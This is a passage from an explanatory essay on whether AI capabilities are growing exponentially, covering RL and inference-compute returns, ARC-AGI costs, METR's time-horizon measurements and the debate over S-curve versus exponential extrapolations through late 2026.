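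How far such a line can be extended is less certain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran RL on Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They fitted a logarithmic curve and an S-curve to the first 200 training steps, where the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable, then continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, so the logarithmic curve increasingly overestimated its scores. The two runs diverged within a doubling of compute, and Ord's argument covers factors of 10,000. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which deals with RL more generally, argues that not every kind of task has a scaling law.

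Companies report log-linear gains in longer runs too. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes "log-linear climbs" over many thousands of RL steps, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth on training tasks and smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen. Both measure progress against the number of steps, which can make returns to compute look better than they are. Microsoft AI raised the response limit from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during training, so a late step could use much more compute than an early one.

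The rising limit fits Ord's claim in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that RL has helped mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought, which cost more to run. Meta's results were more mixed. It penalised long thinking during RL, and on AIME the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again for further gains. RL can therefore cut the cost of an answer as well as raise it. None of these studies estimates how much inference compute would have produced the same gains, so the 10,000-fold figure still depends on OpenAI's charts.

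### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known log-x chart after o1's came in December 2024, when a preview version of o3 scored 75% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a cheaper setting and 88% in a more expensive one. People find these puzzles easy, but o1 had reached only 32%. The chart had cost per task on its horizontal axis, and o3's points were far to the right of o1's as well as far above them. The cheaper o3 setting used more than ten times as much inference compute as o1's cheapest setting, and the expensive one used more than 1,000 times as much. In the expensive setting, o3 made 1,024 separate attempts at every puzzle, each about as long as a 50-page paper, and gave the most common answer. OpenAI had also tuned the model for the test.

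*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, puts the cost at $200 a puzzle for the 75% score and more than $1,000 for the 88%. Ord put the expensive setting at about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. The chart contained no results for o1 and o3 at the same cost, so readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from spending more.

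Ord estimated that better methods and cheaper hardware together cut costs roughly fourfold a year. A thousandfold drop would then take five years, so in his view o3 showed what users could afford in 2030. Prices fell much faster. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 a puzzle, about 1/400 of what o3 had cost eleven months earlier. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 87.5% for what the forum commenter presumes was $44. Ord had already noted in June 2025 that OpenAI's newer models matched the earliest o1 results for about a fiftieth of the cost, while mostly following the same S-curve shifted to the left.

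By November 2026 the top models were scoring close to the test's maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 all at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, and the best score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in early July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. Scores that high are still expensive. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a full run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

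GPT-6 Astra's results also depart from the usual log-x pattern. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the line for one model plotted at several reasoning levels typically flattens as thinking time increases. In the plainer of two test set-ups, where the model could carry forward only its own notes, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. The cost nearly halved, probably because a model that works out a game's rules early needs fewer moves and so uses fewer tokens overall. Low effort did worse than no reasoning at all, so results did not improve steadily with effort.

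### When a costly answer is worth buying

Falling prices are the most general reply to Ord's worry about inference costs. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reaching about 27% took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because companies often make cheap models by training them to imitate stronger ones, and such models do better on tests than in general use.

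Whether a buyer should pay for an answer now depends on what the answer is worth. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a reader raised OpenAI's argument that the value of better models grows exponentially along with their cost. If value were only the wages saved, a model that could do tasks twice as long would be worth twice as much, which could not justify more than doubling the compute. The reader found this too simple, and it fails for answers that nobody can be hired to produce. In an evaluation on 68 research problems in mathematics, GPT-6 Astra solved five at least once, with one successful run costing $218 and another $247. Counting every attempt, the five solutions took over $220,000 of compute, or about $44,000 each, which is little for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find. On most of the other problems, 172 further attempts produced no solution.

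## Evidence that capability is growing exponentially over time

Developers have multiplied their compute every year, so models can improve exponentially over time even if returns to compute diminish. The best evidence of exponential improvement comes from METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. Unlike a percentage score, task length has no upper limit, and an hour of work has a meaning outside the test.

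### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 software and research tasks that a program can score. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. The others take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

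METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and recorded how long they took. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average suited to quantities that vary by multiples, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. People made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and for 21 tasks METR used researchers' estimates instead of timings.

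Each model then attempted every task about eight times, with software tools to work with. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure, and tasks with graded scores had a pass mark set at human level. For each model, METR fitted the formula

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The fit gives the values of h and β that bring the predicted success rates closest to the observed ones. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The table uses β = 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, a typical ratio in METR's results.

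| Human time for the task | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 23% |

Doubling the horizon moves each success rate down one row. This raises the chance of success on any single task by at most 15 percentage points, so a user who always sets tasks of the same length may not find a doubling impressive.

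METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often misread the horizon as the time a model can work unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon may also reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

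### A doubling every seven months

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, a 3,300-fold increase. The line through the leading models implies that the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR reports that exponential growth fits the horizons up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

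The slope of the line is more reliable than any point on it. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models, and a suite of easier tasks inflates every model's horizon. If it inflates them all by the same factor, the line moves up but keeps its slope. Kwa and colleagues argue that even if the horizons are wrong by a factor of ten, the trend leads in under a decade to AI agents that can do much of the software work that now takes people days or weeks. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which would move the dates by about two years at seven months per doubling.

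The trend is similar for 80% horizons, which are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons and double every 204 days. Based on the figures in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the best models take 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time. The similarity between the two trends provides less support than it seems to, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and so are not independent. METR (2026) acknowledges this in a note on the measure's limitations, and adds that doing better on very long tasks can even lower a model's estimated 80% horizon.

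The trend is steeper on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects that METR did not build. Horizons calculated from it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for METR's own tasks over 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that 70 days is too short, because the people who estimated how long the SWE-bench problems take seem to have underestimated the easiest ones. This lowers the horizons of weaker models and makes later progress look faster.

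### The enlarged suite of January 2026

Later models succeeded on most of METR's tasks, so METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of those 31, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and compared the growth rates from the two suites.

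| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row changes little partly because METR reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023. Later starting dates give faster growth, so the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis. If the horizon had grown at a constant rate since 2019, all three rows would show about the same doubling time. The later rows also use fewer models, and anyone quoting a growth rate can get 3.6-fold or 17-fold a year depending on the starting date they choose.

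The new tasks alone made the trend steeper. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. The 131-day figure is barely within the old suite's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days.

The larger suite also narrowed the uncertainty about the best models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

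### A forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on record, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Growth at the 2019 to 2025 rate implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra's median was higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

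In February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The forecast growth from 5 hours to 24 is about 2.3 doublings, and more than half of it had happened within weeks of the forecast. In early March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

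Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails, and it had few left for Opus 4.6. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. At a doubling every four months, the interval spans more than a year of progress, so Opus 4.6 could have been far ahead of the trend or right on it.

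The problem grew with the next generation of models. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. METR also leaves models above that limit out of its trend line, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents, does the same in its extrapolations. This keeps bad data out of the trend line, but it also removes the most capable models, which would be the first to show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already concluded that METR needed much longer tasks, because most of the tasks used for the original figures took people eight hours or less.

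### The update of November 2026

METR published results from a new suite of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued, although models did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

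*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, which is about three times the 3.4-fold yearly growth of the original trend.

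A rough check supports the new doubling time of 3.6 months. The time horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September, when GPT-6 was available. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. The wide interval around the February estimate or the change of tasks could easily explain the difference. A 40-hour horizon is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well short of the 100 hours she guessed in March.

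### How much depends on the human timings

METR treats the length of each task, meaning the time it takes humans, as exactly known, though it often comes from a few successful attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend and carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

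The horizons themselves were less certain. Including uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only the successes leaves out the people who struggled longest. If the timings were consistently wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current rate. Any estimate of whether a model can do a week's work is therefore very approximate.

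Timing errors change the estimated doubling time only if they affect long tasks by a different factor than short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which can't be tested with METR's public data. These professionals would have finished faster than typical experts, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

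The 10% figure accounts for the timing of the tasks but not the choice of tasks, which matters more. When METR changed its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's data, finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling in that range need not represent the same improvement as a doubling from 4 hours to 8.

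### Whether growth has sped up

The table of doubling times suggests that growth is faster than a steady exponential, but a trend fitted to a few recent points can steepen by chance. In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a stricter test on four measures: METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

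Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed one break at any date. The other five curved upwards, and the steepest was a hyperbola.

A flexible enough curve can fit any past data, so Epoch AI scored each curve on its predictions. For METR's time horizon, it first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and tested their predictions on later models. It then added the next model to the fitted data and repeated the test until no models were left. Before looking at the results, it chose the average error over the following six months as its main score. The broad conclusions held up when it prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from three companies, and when it checked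 whether dropping a single observation changed which curve scored best.

The two separate lines predicted best on three of the measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On METR's measure, this amounts to one exponential followed by a steeper one. But several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. The change of slope in 2024 also does not imply further changes. It coincided with heavier use of RL and inference compute, and Ord estimates that RL was cost-effective only while companies spent little on it.

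WeirdML V2 was the only measure that showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. The data also cover only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

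### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a useful second measure because it does not rely on a single test suite. If a 5-point gain still corresponds to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the index's steady rise of 14 points a year is equivalent to a doubling every 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. The two rates agree partly because the 5-point conversion comes from comparing the two measures.

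In November 2026 the index moved above its trend line. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Extending the line from 162.5 in June gives about 168 for that date, so the record was about five months ahead of the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Two models from different companies are unlikely to have both scored this high by chance, but a few months of higher scores are too little to establish a new slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, which estimates that the company's progress is about twice its earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

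### Where the exponential leads

METR's paper extended its original trend and arrived at a central estimate of mid-2029 for a horizon of 167 hours, a working month. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in spring 2027 and 2,000 hours, a working year, in mid-2028. These dates assume that the trend continues, and they apply to the kinds of task that METR measures.

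Cotra suspects that the horizon may stop being a meaningful limit before then. A one-hour task, such as fixing one failing test, is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on what came before. A month-long software project can usually be split into parts that a team works on in parallel, which finishes it faster. If nearly every long project is a bundle of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, but it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. METR's rules already exclude long tasks that are just many separate short ones, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

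By November, Cotra was considering growth faster than exponential. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". This would require the doubling time to keep shrinking as AI systems speed up AI research.

The exponential view assumes only that the existing doubling time will persist. METR says it has not fitted an S-curve because nobody there has seen "any evidence of the exponential growth in time horizon slowing down". With data from only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the measurements would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Every other extrapolation has the same problem. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit the 2026 data equally well but disagree strongly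 about the future.

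## The argument that the exponential is the early part of an S-curve

One of those four curves levels off. No quantity can multiply forever, so both sides accept that METR's time horizon must stop growing exponentially at some point, but they disagree about when. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that this might already have happened. They reanalysed METR's data and put the inflection point, where growth per period stops increasing, at 6 June 2025. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they did not offer a firm forecast of their own.

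### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted this curve to the models' 50% time horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates, and γ is the ceiling. The fitting procedure picks the three constants that minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps, in minutes, between the curve and the measured horizons. The error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots give typical misses of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and about 18 for the exponential.

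On a chart with ordinary axes, the models released since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 lie close to a straight line, which Ge and colleagues read as the middle of an S-curve. But the time horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It doubled every 165 days on average, the same rate METR had found on the same tasks for all models since 2023. Over such a short period, it is hard to tell a straight line from an exponential.

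METR considered an S-curve in its original paper but set it aside because the fitted inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues object that METR published no figures for that comparison, only for the linear and hyperbolic alternatives. The objection is fair, and their refit shows how much the answer depends on the fitting method.

### Errors measured in minutes

METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting twice the true value counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The S-curve minimises errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. For GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes, a prediction twice that high adds 29 to the sum of squared errors. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, a prediction 10% too high adds 300. METR's exponential has a total squared error of about 5,100 over 15 models, and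 a 50-minute miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would account for half of it. METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

The S-curve can therefore score well while badly missing the older models. For example, a logistic curve that is at 103 minutes on 6 June 2025 and passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes would give GPT-4 a horizon of about 5 seconds, nearly 70 times too short. That error would add only about 2 to the mean squared error.

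Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the two curves minimise different losses. They also fitted and scored every curve on the same 15 models, so a curve's low error shows that it fits past data but is weak evidence that it forecasts well. Their S-curve has a further advantage because it has three adjustable constants, one more than METR's exponential.

### The ceiling the curve implies

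Predictions are a better test, and the S-curve predicts a ceiling. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which here is 6 June. METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is about three and a half hours.

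| Model | METR's estimate | Multiple of a 206-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | 289 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 431 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks | 719 minutes | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 generation (November 2026) | about 2,400 minutes | 12 |

Ge and colleagues' list of models ends just before Opus 4.5, although METR had published an estimate for that model, using the same tasks, seven weeks before the preprint's date. The estimate was already above the curve's ceiling, but its confidence interval started at 110 minutes, so it was not enough by itself to refute the curve.

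METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the preprint. The lower end of the model's interval was 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes. The enlarged task suite tends to give higher readings than the old one, by as much as 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to about 320 minutes, roughly the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6.

A March note from METR (2026) lists other reasons to doubt the 12-hour figure. Excluding tasks with public text cuts it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Other reasonable curves for the success rate lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated task lengths might account for a further 30% (possibly anywhere from 0% to 60%). Any one of these corrections leaves Opus 4.6 above the 206-minute ceiling. All three together would bring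 it down to roughly the ceiling, but some of them would also lower the earlier horizons from which the ceiling comes. Such corrections are too small to explain the later jump to about 40 hours on a new set of tasks.

The paper's original title was a question, but it later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past and mentions no refit to newer models, but it now also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

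### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the exponential appearance of METR's data. They split ability into two parts, each with its own S-curve:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The function b(d) is base ability, which comes from pretraining and from later training other than reasoning, and r(d) is reasoning ability, which is zero for models that do not reason before answering. On this account, more data and bigger models drove exponential growth until further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning training, which arrived with o1, then kept the total rising while base ability levelled off.

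In the fitted model, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. A version in which both parts grow exponentially fits far worse, with a mean squared error of 2,875, compared with 204 for the S-curve version. Both errors are much larger than the simple S-curve's 27, partly because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part model to successes and failures on individual tasks, not directly to the horizons.

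The two-part model stays close to METR's projection until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so its ceiling is higher than the simple S-curve's. By June 2026 base ability should have nearly stopped growing and reasoning would be at half its maximum, so the horizon could at most about double from there. METR's original trend, which reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, passes through about four hours in mid-2026, which implies a ceiling of roughly eight or nine hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon in February was already 12 hours, although the interval around that estimate extended below the ceiling. The 40-hour horizons of the autumn are four or five times that ceiling.

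The multiplication lets a new technology raise the whole total by a factor. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version, f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points at least two units of time apart. Each S-curve grows like e^x well before its inflection point, so the product at first grows like e^(kx). Each curve stops adding to the growth after it passes its inflection point, and the coefficient of x in the exponent falls by about one. The product levels off after the last curve does.

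The product of three S-curves with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12 grows about 20-fold per unit of time at first. This rate falls to about 7-fold between times 4 and 8 and 2.7-fold between 8 and 12, and then growth stops. Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential progress whose base shrinks until the final inflection point. On a logarithmic axis such a curve bends downwards throughout, because the growth rate of each S-curve can only fall, and so can that of their product.

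METR's data bend the other way, with faster doubling among more recent models, so the simplified product cannot describe them. The fitted model avoids this problem because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂ × r(d), starts at one and rises only when reasoning arrives, so total growth can speed up. The theorem therefore supports the general point that several S-curves multiplied together can resemble an exponential for a while, but it does not prove that the fitted model is right.

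### Stacked S-curves

Many technologies advance through a series of S-curves, in which a new method takes over as progress on the old one slows. If a new method arrived every two years and multiplied the length of feasible tasks by ten over its own S-curve, task length would rise in equal steps on a logarithmic axis. If the steps overlapped, they would form a nearly straight line rising about 3.2-fold a year, close to the 3.4-fold of METR's original trend.

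This kind of exponential lasts only while new methods keep arriving and each multiplies ability by as much as the one before. If each method instead added a fixed number of hours, growth would be linear. When new methods stop arriving, growth stops within one step, with no sign of it in the earlier data. Ge and colleagues make the same point about reasoning, arguing that continued progress depends on another breakthrough of similar size, which their model cannot predict.

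Epoch AI found a jump and faster improvement when reasoning models arrived, which supports part of this account because a new S-curve should start this way. However, its test could not detect a plateau, since none of its candidate curves flattened.

A slowdown could also be much milder than a plateau. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were doubling every three and a half months in the models of 2024 and 2025. It also drew a trend in which growth returns to the original seven-month doubling by the end of 2026. METR's measurements between February and September 2026 imply a doubling about every four months, so they do not show such a return.

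### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Ge and colleagues might have chosen a bad way to fit their curve, but a better method would not have found the true ceiling either. The reason lies in the formula of the logistic curve. Write its early exponential as E = L × e^(k(t − m)), where L is the ceiling, k the steepness and m the midpoint. The logistic value is then

y = E / (1 + E/L).

Rearranging gives (E − y) / E = y / L, so the fraction by which the curve falls short of its exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of its ceiling, the curve is 10% below the exponential. With a doubling time of four months, that puts it only 18 days behind.

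METR's estimates for the best models are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. An S-curve falls a factor of two below the exponential it first followed only at its inflection point, where it is at half its ceiling. Many models together give a more precise trend than any single one, but a 10% shortfall can still be missed because a slightly lower growth rate can account for it. The table shows three curves that are all at a 40-hour horizon now and grew about tenfold in the past year.

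| Ceiling | A year ago | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 hours | 4.4 hours | 40 hours | 211 hours | 367 hours |
| 4,000 hours | 4.0 hours | 40 hours | 367 hours | 2,010 hours |
| None | 4.0 hours | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |

The past values differ by 10%, which no existing test could detect, but the values two years ahead differ by a factor of 11. METR cites this sensitivity as one reason for not fitting an S-curve. Its other reason, that it has seen no slowdown, is weaker as evidence against a ceiling, because a curve still well short of half its ceiling would show almost no slowdown.

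*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows the same problem in practice by fitting four curves to the data equally well. On average, the steady exponential reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032, and a faster quadratic curve reaches it in December 2029. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches one month. The fourth curve could bend below the exponential, but the data didn't support a bend.

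An S-curve's ceiling cannot be lower than a level that models have already reached, so each new record rules out some S-curves. The one that levelled off at 206 minutes has already been ruled out this way. A ceiling of 400 hours, about ten working weeks, is still compatible with everything METR has measured.

### Forecasts that flattened too early

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the S-curve argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential ends but objects to the assumption that the end is near. His examples are forecasters who kept predicting that a steady trend was about to flatten. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. The annual World Energy Outlook repeatedly forecast that additions of solar power would level off, but solar power kept growing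 at the same rate.

The essay awards its first prize to Ge and colleagues because the next model METR measured landed far above their projected curve. The essay is right that the projection failed, and the ceiling it implied was also too low. But this failure isn't evidence that growth will continue, because a forecast with too low a ceiling can fail whether the true ceiling is twice as high or a thousand times as high.

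Alexander also describes a case where growth did level off. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, beginning with propellers and turbojets, and each generation improved until it reached its limits. The last one stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Faster aircraft were possible, but nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop them. The case fits the account of progress as stacked S-curves, and it shows that a series can end because the next generation is not worth developing.

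Alexander selected all of these examples. A list of forecasts that flattened too early shows little about how often such forecasts are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that were right. The birth-rate and solar forecasts do share a specific error: they place the turning point at the date of the forecast without a reason for that date. Ge and colleagues did give a reason for a turning point, the exhaustion of pretraining and then of reasoning, but they took the dates from the curve fit, which could not determine them.

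### The Lindy rule and its 22%

Ideally, forecasters would predict the end of a trend from its causes, as epidemiologists predict the end of an epidemic from the number of people still susceptible. For a process that nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that something will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the modern era of AI scaling began in 2019, the trend is seven years old, and the default guess is that it will last another seven. Alexander puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

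The figure follows from the assumption that the present is a random moment in the trend's duration. The share of that duration already elapsed, u, is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The trend has lasted seven years, so its total length is 7/u years. It ends within two more years if 7/u is less than 9, which means that u is greater than 7/9. The probability of that is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%. The same formula gives 12.5% for one year and 50% for seven, so the median is seven more years. The average is infinite because extremely long trends, though unlikely, dominate it.

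The result depends heavily on the starting date. The rule, as Alexander states it, measures a trend's age from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI found such a change in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If the trend is two years old, the chance that it changes within the next two years is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. The change could also be a speed-up, as it was in 2024.

A deeper objection is that the rule assumes complete ignorance, but people know something about AI. The rule gives the trend a 10% chance of lasting at least another 63 years. At METR's original 3.4-fold a year, that would multiply the time horizon by about 10^33, which no supply of money or electricity could support. Even seven more years at that rate would take a 40-hour horizon to 210,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work. Because such long durations are impossible or doubtful, some of the probability the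 rule gives them should shift to earlier endings, so 22% is probably too low given everything known.

Alexander offers the rule only as a default for people who distrust detailed models, and asks anyone who predicts a plateau to provide such a model or explain why the default does not apply. The same request applies to anyone who predicts that the trend will continue. Alexander says that forecasters who study data centres and research methods think AI can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. They are unsure whether self-improving AI could speed up scaling after that.

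## The argument that no scale of capability can settle the question

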